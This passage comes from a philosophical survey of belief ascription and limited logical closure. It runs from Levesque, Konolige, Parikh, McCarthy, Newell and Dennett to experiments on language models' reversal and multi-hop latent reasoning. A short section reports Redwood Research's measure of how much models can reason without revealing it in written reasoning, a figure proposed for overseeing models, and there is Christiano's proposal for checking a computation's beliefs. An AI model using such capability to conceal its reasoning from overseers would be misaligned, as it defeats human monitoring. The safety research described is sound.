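Stalnaker's best example is the number 1591. A person asked for its prime factors will probably need a while to find them. If asked instead whether they are 37 and 43, she can check by multiplying. The correct answer carries the same information in both cases, so it is unclear whether she had that information before anyone asked. Stalnaker took the example to show that what matters is how readily a person can get at information for a particular purpose. A theory that replaces possible worlds with stored sentences faces the same difficulty, because finding the right sentence at the right moment also takes work, as when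 the planner stored the closure but still planned a route across the bridge.

There is no generally accepted model of this limited access. In 2026, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote that a realistic theory should drop the assumption that everything a person knows is instantly accessible, but he wasn't sure that anyone could do this without going into the details of how a particular mind works. Stalnaker reinterpreted the ignorance: a student who doesn't know a theorem may lack only the information that a certain sentence expresses a truth, and her mind may also hold separate bodies of belief that she hasn't brought together. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* argues that this strategy fails even if minds are often divided in that way.

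### Levesque's logic of explicit and implicit belief

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (1984) made Hintikka's neglected reading part of a larger theory with two kinds of belief. Explicit beliefs are what an agent actually holds true, and implicit beliefs are everything that follows from them. Levesque kept possible worlds for implicit belief and devised a weaker logic for explicit belief, which he also wanted to be easier for a computer to use.

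He began by replacing worlds, which make each sentence either true or false, with situations, which may make a sentence true, false, neither or both. A situation can leave a sentence neither true nor false because it can be just a part of the world. What happens in the depot, for example, settles nothing about the bridge. A situation that makes a sentence both true and false is stranger, but the logic depends on allowing such situations.

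Longer sentences get their values from their parts by the ordinary rules. A situation makes "not-p" true if it makes p false, "p or q" true if it makes at least one of p and q true, and "p and q" true if it makes both true. However, these rules no longer guarantee that p and "not-p" have opposite values.

Two definitions complete the logic:

- A explicitly believes φ if φ is true in every situation compatible with A's beliefs.
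- A implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every possible world that fits at least one of those situations. A world fits a situation if it agrees with everything the situation makes true or false.

No world fits a situation that makes some sentence both true and false, so such situations affect A's explicit beliefs but not the implicit ones.

Let p be "today is Sunday" and q be "the bridge is closed today". Applied to today, the planner's rule about Sundays amounts to "not-p or q", meaning that either today isn't Sunday or the bridge is closed. Suppose two situations are compatible with the planner's beliefs.

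| Sentence | Situation 1: p is both true and false, q is neither | Situation 2: p is true, q is true | Explicit belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | True | True | Yes |
| not-p or q | True, because not-p is true | True, because q is true | Yes |
| q | Not true | True | No |

The planner explicitly believes both premises but not the conclusion. It implicitly believes the conclusion, because no world fits Situation 1, and the bridge is closed in the only world that fits Situation 2. So the logic gives the result we wanted, that the planner has the information but hasn't drawn the conclusion.

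But the logic gets this result in an odd way. In any situation where p and "not-p or q" are both true, either q is true or p is both true and false. The planner must therefore explicitly believe the sentence "q, or else p and not-p". In this logic, a planner that merely failed to combine two sentences has beliefs that leave open that today both is and is not Sunday, even though nothing in its memory or behaviour suggests that it is unsure about that.

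The logic also still makes an agent explicitly believe many consequences of its beliefs. We can write each belief as one or more clauses, where a clause joins simple sentences or their negations by "or". The logic commits an agent to a further clause exactly when the new clause contains one of the clauses the agent started with. The planner starts with "p" and "not-p or q". The clause "q" contains neither of them, so it doesn't follow. But "p or r" contains "p" for any r, so the planner explicitly believes that today is Sunday or the moon is made of cheese, and infinitely many other sentences like it. A program can check quickly whether one clause contains another, whereas no known method for checking ordinary entailment is guaranteed to be fast.

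Anyone who explicitly believes each of any number of sentences also explicitly believes the single sentence that joins them all with "and". A person checking an inventory may believe every entry without ever having considered the whole list as one claim.

A short review, *Levesque – belief and awareness* (1994), collects several objections. The original logic could not express "all" or "some", a limitation Gerhard Lakemeyer later fixed, and it didn't seem to allow for beliefs about beliefs. Critics found situations, if anything, more mysterious than possible worlds. The logic also still made unrealistic predictions about what agents could work out.

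### Other ways to limit closure

Kurt Konolige dropped worlds and situations in his deduction model, which he published in full in 1986. In this model, an agent A has a base set of sentences, Δ, and a set of inference rules, R. A believes a sentence φ if and only if it can derive φ from Δ by the rules in R, which is written Δ ⊢ᴿ φ. The planner therefore believes that the bridge is closed if its rules include the step from "p" and "not-p or q" to "q", but not if its only rule splits sentences joined by "and".

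The model fits programs well, because an engineer can often list a program's rules, but it is harder to apply to people, whose rules nobody can list. The model itself also doesn't limit how often the agent applies a rule. If the agent has a complete set of logical rules and its base includes Peano's axioms, it once again believes every theorem of arithmetic. Restricting the rules avoids this, but the agent still believes everything those rules can derive, even if the derivation takes a million steps.

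Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept possible worlds and added a filter they called awareness. A explicitly believes φ if A implicitly believes φ and is aware of φ. The sentences A is aware of can be any set, such as only those in words A understands, or only those whose truth A can compute in a second. If the planner is not aware of "the bridge is closed today", the planner believes it only implicitly.

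The logic doesn't explain why someone fails to draw a conclusion, because its filter is flexible enough to fit any such failure. An observer who wants to know whether the planner believes the bridge is closed first has to decide whether the planner is aware of that sentence, and the logic doesn't provide a way to find out. Konolige objected in 1986 that such mixtures of worlds and sentences had no real advantage over a theory of sentences alone.

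Lorini (2018) objected in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* that Hintikka's definition starts with the set of worlds that A leaves open without explaining where that set comes from. He started instead with a belief base, a list of sentences that A explicitly believes. A world is open for A if everything on the list is true in it. A implicitly believes whatever holds in all the open worlds that are compatible with the common ground, which is what everyone involved takes for granted.

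In Lorini's example, two agents both have p in their belief bases, and the first also has "the second agent explicitly believes p". The common ground contains "if p then q". Both agents then implicitly believe q, and the first implicitly believes that the second does. Suppose p is "today is Sunday" and q is "the bridge is closed". Two drivers who have never discussed the bridge can each expect the other to take the long road, provided that everyone in the company knows the bridge is closed on Sundays. Explicit belief in this logic is not closed under any inference. A driver can have "today is Sunday and it is raining" in her belief base without explicitly believing that it is raining, which is as unrealistic in its way as omniscience.

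Klassen and colleagues, including Levesque, wanted something between these extremes, so they replaced the single set of explicit beliefs with an infinite series of levels. A sentence is in level k if the agent could confirm it with at most k units of effort. Level 0 allows some simple steps, such as inferring "q" from "p" and "not-p or q". Each higher level lets the agent split its reasoning into cases one more time. Suppose the van will take the bridge or the tunnel, it will be late if it takes the bridge, and it will be late if it takes the tunnel. No single step leads from these three sentences to "the van will be late". But an agent at level 1 can first suppose that the van takes the bridge, then suppose that it doesn't, and reach that conclusion both times.

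The accounts therefore disagree about even the simplest cases. The table shows whether an agent that explicitly believes "p" and "not-p or q" must also believe two other sentences.

| Account | Must it believe "q"? | Must it believe "p or r"? |
|---|---|---|
| Hintikka's possible worlds | Yes | Yes |
| Levesque's explicit belief | No | Yes |
| Konolige's deduction model | Only if its rules derive it | Only if its rules derive it |
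| Fagin and Halpern's awareness | Only if it is aware of it | Only if it is aware of it |
| Lorini's belief base | No | No |
| Levels of belief (Klassen and colleagues) | Yes, at level 0 | Yes, at level 0 |

### Parikh's objection

Parikh thought that most people who proposed such repairs were wrong to start with a logic that makes everyone omniscient and adjust it until the results looked more human. They should first have asked, in his words, "what is it that we are trying to model?" A theory of knowledge needs a way to measure what a person knows. Without one, we can't tell whether a driver who fails to conclude that the bridge is closed is a counterexample to a logic or someone the logic wasn't meant to describe.

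He tested two of the repairs on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had settled it when he wrote in 2007. If it is true, it is true in every possible world, so by Hintikka's definition everyone believed it. Mathematicians were well aware of the conjecture, so a lack of awareness can't explain why they didn't know it. Others had suggested that people fail to know what is too hard to compute. But the usual measures of difficulty apply to infinite families of questions, and this is a single question. And if the conjecture is true, some sound system of logic has it as an axiom and proves it in one line.

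Parikh also argued against the idea that beliefs are about finely divided contents, so that anyone who believes a sentence believes every other sentence with the same content. In a long series of sentences, each can be obviously equivalent to the next even though it is very hard to see that the first and last are equivalent. If obvious equivalence meant sameness of content, the first and last would have the same content, and anyone who believed the first would believe the last. The same argument also applies to the claim that people believe at least the obvious consequences of their beliefs. A long proof consists of obvious steps, so people who believed every obvious consequence of their beliefs would also believe everything that such proofs can derive from them. Levels of belief avoid this problem only because they count the effort involved.

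Parikh's alternative used the notion of endorsement, which is saying yes when asked whether φ. He defined two ways in which beliefs can fall short of logic:

- A belief state is incomplete if the agent endorses some sentences, φ follows from them, and the agent doesn't endorse φ.
- A belief state is incoherent if the agent endorses some sentences, φ follows from them, and the agent denies φ.

An agent is incomplete if it doesn't endorse a consequence of what it endorses, and incoherent if it denies one. A driver who endorses "today is Sunday" and "the bridge is closed on Sundays" is incomplete if she answers "not sure" when asked whether the bridge is closed today. If she answers "no, it's open today", she is incoherent. An agent who denies a consequence without also endorsing it has both faults. The slave boy in the *Meno* had both at first, because his first answer conflicted with arithmetic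 he already accepted.

Incompleteness also protects people from the effects of incoherence. In ordinary logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so someone who endorsed a contradiction and drew every consequence would endorse everything. Parikh's example is a person who agrees that all men are equal, that Gandhi and Hitler were men, and that Gandhi and Hitler were not equal, but who is still unlikely to agree that pigs fly.

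By these definitions, the planner has neither fault when it comes to the bridge. It answers "closed", as it should, but then acts as if the bridge were open. Parikh treated a mismatch between words and choices as a separate kind of incoherence. His two definitions are therefore useful for describing answers, but they can't replace the other criteria.

An observer can check whether someone has drawn a conclusion. Parikh added that when we expect someone to draw one, we rely less on how far it is from the premises than on what we know of the person's habits. A bartender who sees a customer sit down knows that the customer wants a drink. A woman with a bad cough might phone her husband to say that she has a doctor's appointment at 2:30, and still wonder afterwards whether he realised that she can't collect their daughter at three. That inference is hardly longer than the bartender's, but the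 bartender makes his every day.

### Whether language models draw the consequences

If habits matter more than logical distance, we have to test a language model to find out which consequences it draws. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) is the most direct attempt to apply the logicians' picture to these systems. It treats a model's knowledge as a set of formulas and replaces all-or-nothing entailment with a probability. The probability that f entails g is 1 minus the total probability of the worlds in which f is true and g is false. The paper estimates this probability from how consistently the model answers in different contexts.

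Observers should use this formula with care, because it gives a high value whenever f is improbable. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1% to "the bridge reopened this morning" and is certain that the van will be early if the bridge reopened. Worlds where the bridge reopened and the van is not late have a probability of 1%, so the formula gives 99% as the probability that the reopening entails that the van is late. Yet among the worlds where the bridge reopened, the probability that the van is late is zero. An observer who wants to know what the model would conclude from f should look only at the worlds where f is true.

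Most experiments have been simpler, with testers establishing that a model has learned certain facts and then asking for something that follows from them. The best-known early failure is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, about many celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time, but when given the parent it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models that the researchers trained on invented facts in one order did no better than chance when tested in the other order, though models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

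This last result suggests that the models understood the relation between mothers and sons but couldn't recall the fact when asked in the reverse direction. People have a milder version of the problem. A student who has practised vocabulary from French to English may know at once what "hirondelle" means but be unable to think of the French for "swallow". An observer who used only Hintikka's definition would have to ascribe both beliefs to the student or neither.

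Testers must also make sure that the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inversion of "A is B", and that the right test uses the inverse relation, such as "child of" for "parent of". A model that refuses to swap the names when the swapped statement doesn't follow is reasoning correctly.

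Researchers have disagreed about the cause. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributed the failures to the architecture and held that balancing the two orders in the training data couldn't solve the problem. But *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions, and that the failures came from word order in training, not from a failure to understand inverse relations. The newer result is better evidence about the cause because the experimenters controlled what the models had seen. However, it gives less support to the claim that models draw consequences, since a model trained on facts in both orders may have less left to infer.

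Roi Cohen and colleagues tested in 2024 whether editing one fact stored in a model also changed the facts that depend on it. If a model is edited to record that a man has a new son, it should also list that son as a brother of the man's other children. The editing methods of the time often changed the one answer but not the answers that follow from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

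### Joining two facts without writing anything down

A two-hop question, such as "Which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age when he died?", requires a model to combine two facts. A model allowed to write out its reasoning can first state the age and then identify the element. Testers therefore often require an immediate answer to find out whether the model can take both steps internally.

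In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts, so that the models couldn't have memorised the combined answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts when they had to answer immediately, but did well when they could write out the steps. Even without writing out the steps, they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their original training. So whether a model drew a conclusion from two stored facts depended on how it had learned them and whether it could write out its reasoning.

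In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer network on facts about made-up entities, similar to "Ann's boss is Ben" and "Ben's home town is Leeds". The training data included every individual fact, but only some of the facts also appeared in joined questions, which combine two facts, such as "What is the home town of Ann's boss?" The network later answered new joined questions correctly if the second fact had been used in joined questions during training. If the second fact had only appeared alone, the network's answers stayed near chance however long the training went on.

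The network failed because its upper layers could not look up Ben's home town. When it learned the town as a single fact, the lower layers did the looking up, and the upper layers learned only to turn the result into an answer. In these questions, the network had identified Ben, the middle link, by the fifth layer, which left the upper layers to find his home town. Zhang and colleagues then built a version that sends the output of a first pass through the same layers again. The second step could then use the lower layers too, and the network began to answer questions it had previously failed.

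This result illustrates Stalnaker's point about access in a system whose parts we can inspect. The network stores both premises, and the conclusion follows from them in one step, but it isn't available to the network. No measure of logical difficulty would have predicted which questions the network could answer.

A model may fail to draw a conclusion from two facts even when both are in its prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models a prompt with three people's birth years and three sentences linking other people to them, such as one that gave Bob the same birth year as Ann. The models then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The best models, which had 8 billion weights and had trained on a trillion pieces of text, were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing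 disappeared when 500 pieces of unrelated text surrounded the facts. But these models were small by current standards and had not yet had the further training that turns such a network into a useful assistant.

Larger models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions about real facts for which guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning.

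| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to use the form of the prompt to discourage reasoning, and counted any answer that included it as wrong.

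The prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. These numbers add no information, but they raised Gemini's score on three-hop questions from 18% to 34% and Opus 4's score on two-hop questions from 17% to 31%. Presumably the extra text lets the network do more computation before it answers. In a separate test, Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem several times. Claude Opus 4.5 then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than three quarters of the four-hop ones. The difficulty that Allen-Zhu found with facts stated in the prompt is therefore not a general limit on language models.

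An observer who applies the entailment criterion to such a model has to choose how much computation to allow, as with the levels of belief. If Gemini 3 Pro answers a question correctly only after the 300 numbers, it is more informative and less artificial to report that it succeeds with that much computation and fails with less than to insist that it either believed the answer beforehand or didn't. Written reasoning does more than add computation, because it lets the model build on its intermediate conclusions. Parikh similarly views deduction as an event that changes what a person believes, even though she learns nothing new from outside.

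Models have improved since then. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) reports that Astra is much better at such questions without written reasoning than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a selected set of instructive problems, Sol does badly on all of them, while Astra does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the trend across 14 models from 2019 to 2026 and 43 sets of questions. Without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this length of time had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

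Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that companies track this figure as a lower bound on how much a model can work out without revealing it in its written reasoning. The figure also matters for ascribing beliefs. When GPT-4 stated two facts but not what followed from them, an observer could fairly assume that it hadn't drawn the conclusion. With the models of late 2026, the same omission is much weaker evidence of this, at least for conclusions only a step or two away.

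## Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

When a model's silence no longer shows what it has worked out, an observer can still apply the explanation criterion by asking which beliefs would make sense of everything else the model does. The criterion doesn't require a system to speak, and the observer doesn't need another criterion to supply the first beliefs.

### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it. An ascription can be legitimate but hardly useful, as in his best-known example, the thermostat.

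A simple thermostat turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also ascribed one goal, that the room should be OK, but no other beliefs, not even about whether the heating is on. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But he saw a modest benefit in ascribing them. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the three beliefs fit every design, whereas an account of the mechanism fits only one.

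Ascribing beliefs to a machine is more useful when the machine is more complex. McCarthy's house had a thermostat on each floor and another on the furnace for the hot water that heated the rooms. When the upstairs became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was too cold. Both guesses were sensible things to check, though the actual cause was a stuck valve. Technicians could reason the same way about a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it wouldn't run someone's job, perhaps it believed that he had used up his quota or had just had a turn. A technician could test these guesses while knowing little about the code.

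McCarthy gave several reasons why ascribing beliefs to a program would help even someone who has its whole text, which determines what the program does. The program's state at a given moment is usually hard to observe. Simulating the program together with its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. No finite number of simulations can establish a general statement about how the program behaves. He noted that all his reasons came from the limits of what an observer can find out.

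### Two new kinds of definition

McCarthy thought that people had trouble defining belief partly because they used too few kinds of definition, so he proposed two more. One is definition relative to an approximate theory, where a concept has meaning only within a simplified theory and can't be more precise than that theory. In his example, one ski instructor says that a pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, while another says the pupil fell because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. They can agree without working out how the whole world would have been different, because they share a theory of skiing that treats knee bend and weight placement as separate variables, so they can imagine changing one while leaving the other alone.

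Claims about belief often assume that one belief can change while everything else stays the same. An example is "If the planner had believed that the bridge was closed, it would have taken the long road." Such a claim can be true within a theory even if changing that belief in the real world would change other things too. Suppose a theory makes a quantity u depend on x, y and z, so that u is 3 when all three are 1, and 5 when x is 2 and the others are 1. If all three are 1, it is true within the theory that u would be 5 if x were 2. In the real world, changing x might also change y, and then u might not be 5. Similarly, perhaps nobody can change only one belief in a language model, because its weights don't store facts separately. A claim about what the model would do if that belief were different may still be true within a theory that predicts the model well.

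McCarthy's other proposal was the second-order structural definition. A first-order definition would be a test for single beliefs, a predicate B(s, p) that is true when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. An engineer can write one for a particular machine, but McCarthy thought that no such test could cover all machines. He therefore looked for conditions that a good test must meet. He wrote β(W, M, B) for the claim that B is a good account of belief for machine M in world W. "Good" means that the beliefs are ones we would expect M to have, whether or not they are true. His conditions were roughly these:

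- The beliefs include the obvious consequences of some of them.
- They change in a reasonable way, through inference, observation or messages, and not too fast.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve the goals that the observer ascribes to it.
- Its assertions are among its beliefs, unless the observer also ascribes a goal that involves lying.
- They include beliefs about the machine itself where these are needed.
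- There are no more of them than the behaviour and internal changes require.

The last condition means that a stone, which doesn't do anything, has no beliefs. The list also includes the other criteria, treating what follows from a system's beliefs, what the system says and how it acts as evidence, but none of it as decisive. The delivery planner's answer and its route are evidence of opposite beliefs about the bridge. McCarthy gave no weights for settling such conflicts, and he thought the conditions should stay rather vague.

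In his 1983 note *Ascriptionism*, McCarthy argued that it is fruitless to look for a sentence of the form "P believes p if and only if …". He considered a child who says, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand." The child has no definition of belief and only a vague notion of what dogs think. She says it because it explains more of what she has seen than any single prediction about Fido would. Physicists speak of entropy and momentum for the same reason, although nobody observes either directly. McCarthy added that we could puzzle the child with odd cases, and that her answers would then depend on things she would later agree were irrelevant. He concluded that researchers should study how belief connects to wants and intentions in ordinary cases instead of arguing about borderline ones.

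The advice makes sense for dogs, where everyone agrees about the ordinary cases. It is less helpful for language models, because part of the dispute is whether they are an ordinary case or a borderline one.

### Newell's knowledge level

Engineers describe the same computer at several levels, such as voltages, logic circuits and programs, and a programmer can usually ignore the circuits. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed a level above the program. He called a system at this level an agent and described it as having only goals, knowledge and a body that can act. Its behaviour follows one law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

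Newell then defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from this law. Because this knowledge can be false, philosophers would call it belief. A knowledge-level explanation predicts what the agent will do without describing how it stores or processes what it knows.

The principle often selects several actions, such as all three roads that lead to the customer. Newell added a rule that if some actions serve two of an agent's goals, the agent takes one of those. A planner that wants to reach the customer and save fuel would therefore choose among the roads that do both. If no road does both, the observer also has to assume which goal the planner prefers. If the outcome is uncertain, the observer needs a theory of how to act under risk.

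Newell argued that no such additions would fill every gap. He took an example from Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess's lover has to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he will have to marry. The princess knows which is which and signals a door to him. Her knowledge and goals don't determine which door she chooses, because her wishes conflict and she may have no higher principle that ranks them. So even an observer who knew everything she knew and wanted couldn't tell which door she chose.

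Newell called this incompleteness radical, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may lie beyond knowledge-level explanation. Such explanation works well for predicting that a man can find his own bedroom or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures, but badly for predicting whether he remembers a telephone number he has just looked up or what he will make of new axioms after a short time with them. Newell still accepted closure under entailment, which means that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. He could treat this as an approximation because a description of the agent's program, including its searches and limited memory, can explain the cases where it fails. That answers part of Stalnaker's complaint that idealised theories leave out computation, but Newell admitted that we have no good way to determine exactly which inferences a person will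 draw.

If the planner knows that the bridge is closed, Newell's principle predicts that it will take the long road, but it chose the bridge. The observer can't determine from the principle alone whether they ascribed the wrong knowledge or whether the approximation fails here, in which case an engineer has to look at the program.

He also explained why people find this kind of prediction so easy. An agent's knowledge is mostly about surroundings that the observer can see too, so she can imagine having the agent's goals and work out what she would do, without needing a theory of how the agent works. The method is less reliable for systems that recall things differently from people. For example, GPT-4 was better at naming Tom Cruise's mother than at naming her son when given her name, and an observer using this method would have expected it to be about equally good at both.

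### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His *True Believers* (1981) set out this method and compared it with two others. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its material and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the object will work as designed. Almost anyone can use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, only the physical stance will help.

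An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. She works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Then she predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

Dennett's rule for working out a system's beliefs is to ascribe to it all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a crowded room don't usually know the ratio of spectacle wearers to trouser wearers, because they don't care. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett guessed that the rule would cover more than nine tenths of a person's beliefs, if beliefs could be counted.

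He also warned against taking a speaker's words as the exact content of her belief. A customer who asks for baked beans would be surprised if the waiter asked how many. Conversation often pushes people to state their beliefs more precisely than they hold them, which makes beliefs look more like stored sentences than they are.

One view compares having a belief to having a virus, an internal fact that observers can make good guesses about. Another compares it to having style or talent, which depends on what the person judging is interested in. Dennett drew on both, holding that belief is objective but that only someone who takes the intentional stance can see it, and only successful prediction confirms it. On his view, if the stance reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the fullest sense. He had earlier been more cautious, saying in a passage quoted in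 Stephen Stich's essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that whether something is an intentional system is a practical question, separate from whether it really has beliefs.

Philosophers now call this family of views interpretationism. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes a definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 paper *What does ChatGPT want?*: a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) gave a similar definition but required that the hypothesis explain the behaviour well. Both definitions have the "if and only if" form that McCarthy considered fruitless. They therefore imply that a system has no beliefs if nobody could usefully predict or explain its behaviour this way, whereas the one-way explanation criterion leaves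 that open. The words "sufficiently well" in Goldstein and Lederman's definition keep the vagueness that McCarthy wanted to preserve.

### Thermostats, lightning and apple trees

The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that McCarthy's claim about thermostats having beliefs refuted the whole approach. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. Dennett went even further than McCarthy. He said that the intentional stance works on clams, and that gardeners in places with late spring storms should plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best.

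Some interpretationists accept such results. Lederman and Mahowald point out that their definition allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and doesn't require consciousness, sentience or intelligence. Perhaps, then, Searle was really noticing that a thermostat isn't conscious. But if a thermostat can have beliefs, we learn little about a chatbot from being told that it has them too. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) avoids the dispute by studying what it calls "as-if" agency. Even if thermostats lack something important, it is still worth explaining in what sense they behave as though they were agents, by comparing their behaviour with what a theory of ideal rationality prescribes.

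A better reply is that the criterion requires belief to be the best explanation of the behaviour. Physics explains lightning better than desires do. A wiring diagram predicts everything that the three beliefs attributed to the thermostat predict, and also what will happen if someone cuts the wire to the furnace. On this reading, neither lightning nor the thermostat has beliefs.

But this reply seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance, since someone with a complete diagram of a human brain might no longer need to mention the person's beliefs. McCarthy's point about simulations helps answer this objection. The diagram would let the observer predict each movement, but she could still miss the general pattern that the person will go wherever he thinks there is beer. A thermostat's behaviour has no general pattern that its diagram doesn't already make obvious.

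### When several explanations fit

McCarthy worried that two quite different sets of beliefs might satisfy his conditions for the same machine. He thought this would rarely happen, and compared the task to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the cryptogram is very short. A thermostat is like a very short cryptogram, because its behaviour fits equally well with the belief that the room is too cold and the belief that its own reading is too low. If a system has several good accounts, McCarthy's rule was to ascribe only the beliefs they all share.

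The comparison works only if observers rule out strange explanations. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, notes that bizarre enough beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. For example, a planner that sends its vans over a closed bridge might want them to be late. Wilder therefore sees no way to avoid using some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances.

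Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, tried to avoid choosing among explanations by considering all the reasonable ones at once. He was thinking about people who use a question-answering system, A, to check on another computation, C. They need A to be better informed than C, since otherwise C might act on something that A has missed. But there are many ways to say what C believes. If C plays chess, an observer could assume that it is trying to win and infer what it believes about the rules. She could also assume that it is trying to play like a human and infer what it believes about human players. Christiano called his requirement ascription universality, and it has four parts:

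1. Ascribe to A whatever it answers when asked, which is the assent criterion.
2. Ascribe beliefs to C by every reasonable procedure.
3. A's beliefs dominate another set of beliefs if an observer who knew both would go by A's. Suppose A expects 7 millimetres of rain and the beliefs ascribed to C imply 2. An observer who hears both figures should then expect about 7, and this should remain so whatever else she learns about the two sets of beliefs.
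4. No single system can dominate every computation, so A may grow with C. A family of such systems is ascription universal if, for every C, the member matched to C dominates all the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

When there are several good accounts of a system, McCarthy's rule keeps only the beliefs they agree on, to avoid crediting the system with too many beliefs. Christiano's rule guards against crediting it with too few, in cases where that mistake would put people in danger.

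One critic replied that inferring beliefs from outputs has the same problem as inferring preferences from outputs. The critic claimed to have shown that inferring preferences this way is impossible in general, even for an observer who favours simple explanations. If an agent isn't perfectly rational, the observer has to decide in advance how it is irrational, and this decision determines which beliefs she finds, so the critic said she is "prescribing beliefs" to the agent. The criticism doesn't refute Christiano outright, because he doesn't need to find the one correct set of beliefs. But it does apply to the word "reasonable" in his definition, which he called the definition's biggest source of informality. His guide was that the ascription procedure shouldn't do the hard work itself, since without some such limit a perverse procedure could ascribe the contents of a whole encyclopedia to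 a stone.

Another reader objected that domination depends on the observer's point of view and asked why people should rely on an observer who knows less than they do. Christiano thought the observer's verdict would still be reassuring, but he agreed that the problem seemed to come from a defect in his definition, which he had presented as preliminary.

### The assumption of rationality

Newell and Dennett both assume that the system is rational, as does Goldstein and Lederman's definition. Many real systems fall well short of that, as did the students who said that the ball costs ten cents. Dennett starts with a perfectly rational agent, which believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, and revises downward as circumstances dictate. Starting there does less harm than it might seem to, because an observer needs only the few implications that affect what the system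 is about to do. But Dennett set the hard cases aside in that essay and gave no rule for how far to revise. The observer can therefore decide either that the planner is rational and believes that the bridge is open, or that it is less than rational and believes that the bridge is closed.

Dennett also gave a human example, in which a man in a bar telephoned a biologist to settle a bet, asked whether rabbits were birds, and said "Damn!" when he heard that they weren't. He had apparently bet money that rabbits were birds, but we still hesitate to say that he believed it, because it is hard to understand how an adult could.

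In everyday life, people allow for irrationality when they explain behaviour. Newell noted that they take account of forgetting and of how little anyone can think through in a hurry, and that explanations with these allowances often predict better than ones that assume full rationality. Wilder adds that economists learned a good deal by comparing people with an ideal of rationality they don't meet. The comparison led to ideas such as satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough) and rational inattention (ignoring information that isn't worth the effort).

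Jessica Hullman (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, describes a speaker whose audience objected to the word "beliefs" in a talk about language models. The speaker answered that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent, and that the beliefs researchers measure depend on how they measure them. If that is right, some inconsistency doesn't rule out that a model has beliefs. We need to know how coherent the model is, which an experiment can measure.

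### Can one number predict what a model will do?

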